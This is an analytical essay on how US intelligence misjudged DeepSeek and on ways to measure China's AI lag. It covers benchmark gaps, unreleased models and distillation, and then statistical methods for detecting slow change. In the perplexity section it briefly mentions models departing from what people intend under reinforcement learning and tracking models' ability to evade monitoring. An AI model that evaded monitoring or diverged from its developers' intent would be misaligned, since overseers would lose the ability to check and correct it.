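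The Pentagon reports are weak evidence that intelligence analysts knew about DeepSeek. Employees may try a chatbot out of curiosity, and in a letter to the Pentagon that February, US Senator Budd (2025) was concerned that work devices had connected to Chinese servers. A remark by Senator Mark Warner is more suggestive. Although he was vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and had access to classified briefings, Warner asked reporters, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" (Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025)). The agencies had apparently not settled the question for him. But we cannot tell from the public record whether analysts missed DeepSeek, misjudged it, or wrote a warning that nobody took up.

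The Cipher Brief article lists signs that analysts could have used, including DeepSeek's large office and the subsidies for computing power in its home city, Hangzhou. These signs were weaker than they look in hindsight, because other companies also had large offices and could apply for subsidies. The published models and papers were better evidence because few Chinese companies could have produced them. Analysts also had few companies to watch. According to the 2024 interview, seven Chinese start-ups were building large models, and the four technology giants bring the total to eleven. Two years before R1, Fortune (2023) reported worries among officials and experts that the United States was investing too little in analysing public information.

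### Did Chinese companies only imitate?

The assumption that China could not compete combined several narrower ones, and the evidence against some is stronger than against others. One was that Chinese companies copied American inventions instead of making their own. Many people in China believed this too. Liang himself said the real gap with the United States was "the difference between originality and imitation", and he wanted DeepSeek to close it.

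V2 was already evidence that it could. As a language model writes, it stores data about every earlier token, which takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's engineers found a way to compress these data to between 5 and 13 percent of the memory needed in the usual design. They also refined an existing design called a mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

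DeepSeek invented some of the methods it used to build R1, but its aim was less original, since OpenAI had already shown that a reasoning model was possible. American companies have also accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan takes the accusations seriously but argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not explain the innovations in Chinese papers. Witnesses at a House hearing in April 2025 also warned against dismissing China's gains as mere imitation (Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025)).

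### What $5.6 million paid for

Another assumption was that only companies with the largest budgets could build frontier models. Many people thought DeepSeek had disproved it, because the V3 report put the cost of training at $5.576 million. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Item | Cost | Included in the $5.576 million? |
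|---|---|---|
| Main training run of V3 | $5.328 million | Yes |
| Teaching V3 to handle longer texts | $0.238 million | Yes |
| Final training, to make V3 useful to people | $0.01 million | Yes |
| Earlier research, trial runs and data | Not published | No |
| Buying the 2,048 chips | About $51 million at an assumed $25,000 each | No, only rent |
| Training R1 | Not in the V3 report | No |

The company stated plainly that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* notes analysts' objection that it also left out buying the chips, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars. Many people compared the figure with an American company's total AI budget, which was a poor comparison because of these omissions.

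The narrow figure is credible, however. A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in a training run at six times the active parameters times the tokens of training text:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses more detailed formulas and calculates 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2.5 million hours of chip time, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. V3 was cheap to train for its size mainly because only a small part of the model was active at once, and its cost still followed the usual relation between size and cost.

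Other developers' costs look similar when they count the same way. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour. It presents training time as a more representative measure. The developers had to run several experiments to find good settings for the later stages, and unstable machines made some stages take days longer than planned.

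DeepSeek was also well funded. High-Flyer had been worth as much as $8 billion, and ChinaTalk quoted a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that the company had access to 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips. At the same assumed price, those would cost $1.25 billion. If Patel was even roughly right, R1 showed that a company could come close to the frontier without the largest budget, but it didn't show that a small budget was enough.

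### Had export controls fixed the gap?

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2023 it tightened the rules. The A100 cluster that DeepSeek used dated from 2021, before High-Flyer founded the company, so the controls came too late to stop it. DeepSeek may also have evaded the controls. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*.

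Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser when the controls began, still defends them. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he says DeepSeek's head would name compute as his main constraint, which fits Liang's complaint in 2024. Sullivan considers the American lead in chips huge, but he says the story of the AI lead that should follow from it is "yet to be fully written". Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, similarly says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that a lead in computing power provides extra time at most.

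In July 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about twice as much computing power as the world's best because their model designs and training were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, for a total of four times as much. At that ratio, a Chinese company with a quarter of an American rival's chips would effectively have a sixteenth of the rival's computing power. Closing the efficiency gap would raise that to a quarter without any new chips, and an analyst who tracked only chip shipments would see no change.

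The controls may still have slowed DeepSeek down, since nobody knows what it would have built with unlimited chips. But it was a mistake to assume that restricting chips, which are only one input, would also cap how capable its models could be.

### An unexpected company

R1 most clearly disproved the assumption that a company outside the known leaders could not matter. The public evidence against that assumption had also been the strongest, since V2 had forced China's largest technology companies to cut their prices eight months earlier. Even people close to Liang had shared it. One business partner, recalling Liang's plan for a 10,000-chip cluster, said, "We thought this was only possible from giants like ByteDance and Alibaba" (interview quoted in Fortune, 2025).

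### Gradual change, suddenly noticed

Most of what alarmed investors on 27 January was already public. The training cost had been available for about a month, as had V3's benchmark results, which DeepSeek described as comparable to those of leading American models such as GPT-4o. The full version of R1 and a free app were new. The app let people who had ignored technical papers try the model themselves, and within days it was the most downloaded in over 120 countries.

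The progress was quick, though. DeepSeek went from V2 to R1 in eight months, and matching OpenAI's reasoning model within about five months was a real jump. These steps were visible, unlike the drift in fish stocks, which was too slow for anyone to see, but few officials were following them. An annual review of Chinese AI could have missed nearly all of them.

R1 also fits the trend that followed. In July 2025 another Chinese start-up, Moonshot, released Kimi K2, which drew wide interest from developers. In 2026 DeepSeek released V4, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off a new debate in Washington, according to Chan in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the best Chinese models still trailed the American frontier by several months or more. If R1 had been a fluke, the gap should have widened again, and if China had overtaken the United States with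 R1, Chinese models should have been ahead by then.

This supports the view that the reaction was too strong, which fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations were discussing by 31 January in *DeepSeek* (2025). Investors made the clearest error, because cheaper models had not reduced the demand for chips. Nvidia was worth about $2.9 trillion after the fall and about $5 trillion by late 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Officials had better reason to be alarmed, because they had been wrong about who could compete. By March 2026, AI was a major theme of the American intelligence agencies' annual threat report, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

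### What China is racing for

American analysts underestimated Chinese developers' abilities, and they could still misjudge those developers' aims. Leading American laboratories say they are trying to build AGI, so analysts may easily assume that China is too. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Assuming that China shares this goal could be mirror imaging, but the assumption may also be correct.

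DeepSeek seems to be aiming for AGI. Liang said so in 2023 and 2024, and again at an investor meeting whose minutes leaked in July 2026. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he called AGI the "main quest", had little interest in consumer products and had considered closing them. People often exaggerate their ambitions to investors, but Liang has been consistent for three years and has turned down easier ways to make money.

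Chan argues that most of China is running several other races. He says the government wants AI to improve manufacturing, health care and public services, while companies concentrate on making models cheap, getting people to use them and putting them into machines. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a priority in China's latest five-year plan. Buchanan also divides the competition into separate contests: building the best models, spreading them around the world and using them for national security. He fears the United States could win the first and lose the third.

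The two sides are partly describing different actors. Liang's statements are good evidence about DeepSeek but poor evidence about the Chinese government, and the government's plans don't show what Liang will do. DeepSeek's supply of Chinese chips suggests that the state has not made the company's goal a national project. According to the minutes, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest AI chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 chips of that generation in 2026, so DeepSeek's share would be about 2 percent. But Liang told investors that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did, because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

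It is harder to tell whether Chinese companies prefer cheap deployment or have settled for it. Chan attributes their choices partly to government priorities and partly to shortages of chips and capital. A company that wanted AGI but could not afford the largest training runs would also work on efficiency and look for customers. If Chinese chips become plentiful and companies put most of them into much larger training runs, that will show that the shortage had been holding them back and that analysts who inferred the companies' aims from their earlier behaviour were wrong.

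## Measuring a rival's AI lead

An analyst who knows what a rival is aiming for still has to judge how far it has come. In October 2026 newspaper reports put China six months behind the United States in AI, two to three months behind, or 3 percent behind. These claims need not conflict, because people use "lead" for three different quantities. The lag in months is the time a follower takes to match the leader's earlier result on the same tests. The score gap is the difference between the two countries' best results on a single date. The gap in usable power is the difference in what each country can do with its AI, which depends on its compute, how widely people use the systems, and what its armed forces have done with them.

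### A constant lag and a growing gap

Epoch AI found that the best score on its combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in steps. Suppose a leader gains 6 points a year for two years and 14 a year after that, and a follower repeats every step exactly six months later.

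| Year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 133 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 142 | 139 | 3 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 149 | 142 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 156 | 149 | 7 | 6 |

The follower stays six months behind, but the difference in ability more than doubles and would continue to grow if progress kept speeding up. The lag can also shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. If the follower stayed 3 points behind after the leader sped up, its lag would fall from six months to about two and a half.

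Something like this may have happened in 2026. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would have meant a lag of about seven months. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a report that Chinese developers had cut their lag from seven months to four could be true even if the difference in ability had not changed. The two averages may not be exactly comparable, but the calculation is a reason to ask for both the lag in months and the gap in points.

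### Estimates from 2026

The most systematic estimates come from Epoch AI, which compares the two countries on its index, and from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that another Chinese company released in June. The 3 percent figure is from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, and the state newspaper China Daily reported it in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Jake Sullivan gave his estimate at a Harvard forum, which The Harvard Crimson covered in *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

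| Estimate | Gap | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Time between American and Chinese models' reaching the same index score |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Government tests, some of them private |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity | Similar tests, matched to American models' release dates |
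| Bloomberg Intelligence | About 3 percent | Difference in performance between top models |
| Sullivan | About 6 months | Personal judgment |
| Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University | 2 to 3 months | Personal judgment |

The lag varies considerably around Epoch AI's average. In July 2025 a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 145.3 on the index, about what Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored less than four months earlier. Leading Chinese models released in September, November and December scored no better, while American scores kept rising, so by December the lag on these figures was more than eight months. The lag is shortest on the day a Chinese company releases a strong model, which is also when people are most likely to ask about it. The scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, or roughly two months of progress.

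CAISI's method resembles the marking of a school examination in which the questions differ in difficulty. CAISI gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. The DeepSeek evaluation used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On CAISI's published scale, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. But on a task easy enough for DeepSeek's model to solve 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 could do less than 3 percentage points better.

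This is the main reason a percentage gap is hard to interpret. CAISI's results for the two models on nine benchmarks show how much the gap depends on the choice of tests.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 44% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 42% |
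| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% | 9% |
| Two science benchmarks, averaged | 87.5% | 82% | 6% |
| Three mathematics benchmarks, averaged | 98.3% | 96.3% | 2% |

A simple average of all nine benchmarks puts DeepSeek's model 17 percent below GPT-5.5. Without the three benchmarks in the top rows, the gap is 4 percent. DeepSeek's technical report did not feature those three, and CAISI calculated that the company's results implied a lag of about two months. But CFR, an American foreign policy institute, quotes DeepSeek's paper as putting V4 three to six months behind the best models.

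CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them for their results, and developers cannot train on the private ones. However, outsiders cannot check the private tests, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. Small choices about how to run a test also affect scores. With GLM-5.2, CAISI used a mathematics prompt that the model's developer, Z.ai, had supplied, and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it, a larger difference than the whole gap in the Bloomberg figure.

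Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese AI at 15 percent early in 2026 and 9 percent in May. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported its June figure of 6 percent. The decline probably reflects some real progress, since models from several Chinese companies now rank near the top. But Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). Such different figures for much the same period suggest that the two organizations measured different things. Percentage gaps also shrink as benchmarks saturate, whether or not the follower is catching up.

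Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, shows how much one model's results can vary between tests. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). An independent index ranked it third in the world. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes, found it far behind the best American models in cybersecurity. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting a flaw in a browser's code, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did in 20. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth in the independent index because American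 companies had released better models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Sullivan said the American advantage "nets out" to about six months and credited it largely to chips. He gave no formula for the estimate. It is close to the measured lags but may not be independent of them, since anyone who follows the subject will have seen Epoch AI's average.

Commentators also disagree about the trend. In November, a month after the 3 percent figure, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that a nine-month lag was possible because of export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. CFR had suggested that the gap might be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their own research.

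### Models that nobody outside has tested

All the measured lags compare models that companies have released. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so a Chinese model that matched it would have been four months further behind counting from the announcement. In general,

true lag = observed lag + American delay in releasing − Chinese delay in releasing

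If Chinese models appear seven months behind, but American companies hold their models back for six months and Chinese companies for one, the true lag is 12 months. If the delays are reversed, it is two months.

The delay before American companies release their best models may be growing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some evidence of what such models can do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, Chinese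 models would seem to catch up with American ones and eventually overtake them, even if the true American lead were growing.

Less is known about the Chinese delay. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China also operates models it has not made public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than it looks. Chinese companies have published many of their strongest models, but an intelligence service should not assume that they will keep doing so.

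### Indicators, from chips to published papers

Because tests cover only finished models, analysts also watch the inputs. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track both inputs and performance thresholds.

Chips can give the earliest warning, because companies need them before they can train a large model. Sullivan said that China produces only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent. On those figures, an analyst who counted only the output of Chinese factories would miss nine-tenths of the total. Smugglers hide chips behind shell companies, and a developer who rents chips in a data centre abroad never imports any. Export approvals can instead lead analysts to overestimate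 the supply. The Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had arrived when The Cipher Brief described the approvals, because Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Chip counts also don't measure efficiency, which Liang Wenfeng had said DeepSeek needed to improve.

A site's power supply and data centres limit how many chips it can run. If each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, needs 1.5 kilowatts, a site with a 150-megawatt connection could run about 100,000 chips. Substations and cooling plant show up in satellite photographs, often many months before the site trains a model. But photographs cannot show whether the halls are full, who is using the chips, or whether the chips are used to train a new model or answer customers' questions. A government could also hide a large project by spreading it over several ordinary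 sites or using computers abroad.

Staff movements are an early but ambiguous sign of a new project. If a dozen specialists in one technique join the same company, or well-known researchers move to a military institute, they may be starting work that will not produce results for a year or more, or they may have moved for better pay. People on a secret project can also stay on their old employer's payroll, and headcount is a weak measure in a field where a small team can matter more than a large one.

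Publications reveal methods, and they were among the best evidence about DeepSeek before R1. But they usually appear after the work is finished, and a high total does not prove a lead. Caixin Global reports that Stanford's index ranked China first in publications but credited the United States with 50 leading models to China's 30. A laboratory can hide its work by not publishing, though a lack of papers may also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and inferred that the work had become secret. The inference is weaker in AI because companies also keep methods secret for commercial reasons.

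Released models are the most direct evidence of a rival's ability, but they arrive later than other evidence. Open-weight models are especially useful because an analyst can run them privately and repeat any test. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and ran them on its own servers. A test result establishes only a minimum, though, since the developer may have a better unreleased model. A model can also overstate its developer's own skill if the developer tuned it to well-known tests or trained it on a competitor's outputs.

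### What distillation does to the measurements

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). The government called this "industrial-scale distillation", ABC News reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an American official who called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

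The dispute matters for forecasts. A company that relied wholly on distillation would always trail the American developers, because it cannot distil a model until it has access to that model. It would fall further behind if American companies blocked its accounts or stopped releasing their best models. A company with its own methods would be much less affected. If Chinese progress slows sharply after a crackdown, that will support the official's view, unless a chip shortage slows it at the same time.

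Distillation might also explain why Chinese models do better on familiar public tests than on CAISI's private ones, since a copied model may have learned the answers without all the underlying skill. But the same pattern would appear if a company published only flattering benchmarks, so the difference in scores cannot show how much any company copied. Officials who attribute every Chinese advance to copying risk repeating the mistake they made before R1.

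### Kaplan's case against relying on one measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist recommended in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (Pachocki, 2026). Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Companies could agree not to pass certain perplexity limits until they could better understand and monitor their models.

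Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises these drawbacks.

The text-prediction measure doesn't capture what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and are rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined index of ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 yet scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on prediction would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also evade a limit by training in a way that worsened the prediction figure without weakening the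 model. A limit on the first stage would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend.

Kaplan was discussing limits for developers, but the first two objections apply equally to an intelligence service. If the index uses roughly the same scale as Epoch AI's, the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 represent about 13 months of progress at 14 points a year. An analyst who had only a rival's text-prediction figures would have missed all of that progress. A rival that wanted to appear weak could also easily publish poor figures.

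In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much open-weight reasoning models improve in ways that perplexity does not capture. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov thinks the figure may not apply to closed models.

Kaplan also suggests tracking overall ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last would be especially useful to a foreign analyst because it affects whether a lag of a few months will grow, but it is also one of the hardest to observe from outside.

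### From better models to usable power

A country with the better model may not gain more from it. A CNAS report argues that even AGI would bring a state wealth or influence only if it could do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. The report expects limits on AGI's effects on economic growth, the flow of information, military strength and domestic politics, and on the danger of losing control of the systems.

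Lower cost can offset part of a lag in ability. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek's model cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. According to China Daily, developers on OpenRouter, a service that connects them to many companies' models, used DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash more than any other model in the 30 days to early October. But many customers buy directly from American companies, so OpenRouter's traffic is a poor guide to total use.

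The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in AI means little when armed forces take years to absorb the technology. The side that first connects an adequate model to its data and command systems may gain more than the side with the best model. No public index measures this integration.

On AI, the annual threat assessment that the American intelligence agencies released on 18 March 2026 deals mainly with rank and ambition. According to The Cipher Brief, it calls China "the most capable competitor in this field" and says that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. It also says that AI has already influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts. Readers can't tell from these statements how large the American lead is or how the agencies would recognise its loss. They could also easily mistake the 2030 date for a forecast, when it is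 a goal that the agencies attribute to China. If the agencies published an estimate of how far China lags, with a range and the method used, readers could check in later editions whether the agencies had revised the estimate far enough.

### The same problem seen from Beijing

Chinese analysts have to judge American models they cannot download, including some that nobody outside the companies can use. They can test the public versions, but safeguards block some dangerous requests, so their tests may understate what the models can do in cybersecurity. CAISI ran its capability tests with many of these safeguards switched off.

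American companies reveal a great deal in other ways. Their employees talk to reporters and publish proofs from unreleased models. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT in September as examples of systems that could help people find and exploit security flaws, ABC News reported. The remark shows concern but does not indicate how far ahead Chinese intelligence believes the Americans are.

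Mirror imaging could mislead both governments. A Chinese analyst might assume that Washington can put a private laboratory's best model to military use as readily as Beijing can. But in 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the resulting dispute with the Pentagon went to court. American analysts may assume that China is more unified than it is. According to The Cipher Brief, the threat assessment refers to a coordinated national strategy, while CNAS found a "messy and still-developing mix" of approaches to AGI.

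If Washington underestimates China, it may base its policy on a lead it no longer has. If it overestimates China, it may rush its own laboratories at the expense of safety work, the "race to the bottom" that Sullivan warned of at Harvard. Either mistake would matter more near AGI. CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse the circumstances in which it might act to keep China from building such a system, but also warns that AGI may not arrive suddenly or observably. A false alarm could then lead to a confrontation over a system that did not exist.

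Beijing faces similar dangers. If it underestimates unreleased American models, it may enter a crisis without knowing how exposed its networks are. If it overestimates them, it may conclude that it must act before the gap becomes permanent, as Moltke concluded about Russia in 1914. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may judge the balance of power differently and both go to war expecting to win. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis.

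## Methods for detecting slow change, and how well they work

Suppose an office receives regular reports on the size of a rival's force. Each report contains random error with a standard deviation of one unit, and at some point the true level rises by half a unit and stays there. An analyst who judges the reports one at a time will probably miss the rise because it is smaller than the usual error. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method for catching such changes, the cumulative sum, which keeps a running total of small excesses over a baseline. Bourazas (2026) sets out the steps in *Statistical Process Control*.

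1. Subtract the baseline from the new report.
2. Subtract an allowance, usually half the rise that the office wants to detect. Here that is 0.25.
3. Add the result to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total passes a threshold, here 8.

As a formula:

new total = max(0, old total + report − baseline − 0.25)

If the first three reports are 1.34 above the baseline, 0.45 above it and 0.13 below it, the total rises to 1.09 and then 1.29 before falling to 0.91. A fourth report 0.94 below the baseline brings it back to zero. Because of the allowance, the total tends to fall back toward zero when nothing has changed, and only a lasting rise of more than 0.25 will keep pushing it up. Without it, random errors alone would carry the total ever further from zero.

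The table compares this method with a simpler rule that raises an alarm when any single report is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. The figures for the cumulative sum come from SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999).

| True rise, in standard deviations | Average reports until the alarm, simple rule | Average reports until the alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 741 | 737 |
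| 0.25 | 336 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

With weekly reports, the cumulative sum would catch the half-unit rise in about seven months on average, and the simple rule in about three years. Either would give a false alarm about once in 14 years. With only yearly reports, the cumulative sum would take 29 years, which is too slow to be of much use. The simple rule catches large jumps sooner, and people often run both.

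A force that keeps growing is easier to detect than one that rises once and stops, because the increase soon becomes large enough for either method to detect. If the true level rises by 0.05 with each report, the cumulative sum detects the change after roughly 20 reports and the simple rule after roughly 30.

### When the assumptions fail

These figures hold only if the errors are independent, the office knows their usual size, and the baseline is correct and fixed. If the baseline is 0.25 too low, the cumulative sum will give a false alarm every 84 reports instead of every 737. If it is 0.25 too high, the half-unit rise will take 84 reports to detect instead of 29. A moving baseline is worse. If it closes a tenth of the gap after each report, the half-unit rise will add less than 1 to the expected total, compared with a threshold of 8, before the apparent rise shrinks below the allowance.

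Errors that carry over from one report to the next also cause false alarms. Bourazas finds that a cumulative sum designed to give one false alarm in 200 reports gives one in 38 when half of each error carries over. Intelligence reports that rely on the same photographs or the same informant will contain such errors. Even a genuine alarm shows only that the reported figures have risen. In the early 1960s, American estimates of Soviet medium-range missiles rose partly because satellites were finding more of the sites.

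The best evidence for the cumulative sum in a warning system comes from public health. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) used simulated hospital data with added outbreaks to compare it with three alarms that American health departments were using. Those alarms compared each day's cases with an average of about a week of recent cases. With all the methods set to give false alarms equally often, the cumulative sum did significantly better in all 12 scenarios.

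But the simulated outbreaks lasted only 3 to 15 days. To allow for seasons and weekends, Fricker and colleagues first fitted a trend to recent weeks and then added up the departures from it. This works for a sudden outbreak, but the fitted trend would absorb most of the growth in a build-up that lasts for years.

### Old estimates and new analysts

An office can keep a fixed baseline without statistics by printing an estimate from five or ten years ago beside the new one. Growth of 8 percent a year would then appear as an increase of 47 percent over five years or 116 percent over ten. Disease researchers take a similar precaution over shorter periods. *Evaluation of the application of sequence data to the identification of outbreaks*, a study of a pig virus, tested leaving a four-week gap between the baseline and the weeks under examination so that the start of an outbreak would not raise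 the baseline.

Comparing a current estimate with an old one takes little time, but it can mislead if the definition of what is counted has changed, as it may have between the Pentagon's first count of Chinese warheads and its later ones. It can also mislead if the old estimate was wrong. If analysts estimated 200 missiles when a rival had 100, and correctly estimate 200 now, the comparison will show no growth even though the number has doubled. An office therefore needs to keep both the figure it published and its best current judgment of what that figure should have been.

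Heuer thought analysts new to a subject might see what their colleagues had overlooked. However, Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. A senior analyst can still be new to a particular country, though. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that forecasters who draw on many fields tend to do better than narrow specialists, which is a reason to borrow an experienced analyst from another desk.

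The borrowed analyst would have to write an estimate before reading the office's last one, which would otherwise anchor the new estimate. Newcomers also bring their own assumptions, as Team B did.

### Indicator lists

In the late 1940s, a series of crises, above all the Soviet blockade of Berlin, led analysts to begin compiling lists of indicators, the steps a foreign power might take before going to war. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), describes how the system grew after North Korea's surprise attack on South Korea in June 1950. Within weeks an interagency group, the Watch Committee, was meeting at least once a week. It lasted 25 years and for most of that time had its own full-time research staff.

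Writing a list of indicators in advance makes it harder for analysts to shift their standard later. If they decide beforehand that a second shipyard would matter, they cannot easily call it routine once the rival builds it. Grabo thought that the most accurate warning usually came from a long, detailed review of information received over weeks or months, and that analysts on daily duty had no time for one. She wanted some analysts to do nothing but study indications in depth. Their work would also address the complaint in the American review of the 1973 war that analysts compared each day's reports with the previous day's.

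Grabo's argument rests on her 30 years of experience as a warning analyst rather than on a test. A fair test would compare offices that used lists with similar offices that did not, and count false alarms as well as successes. The lists were also meant mainly for detecting military attacks. Grabo thought specialists should mostly handle warning about newer problems, such as terrorism and economic shocks. Indicators of AI progress would need revising even more often than indicators for those problems, and each revision is an opportunity to change the standard.

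### The CIA's Bayesian trials

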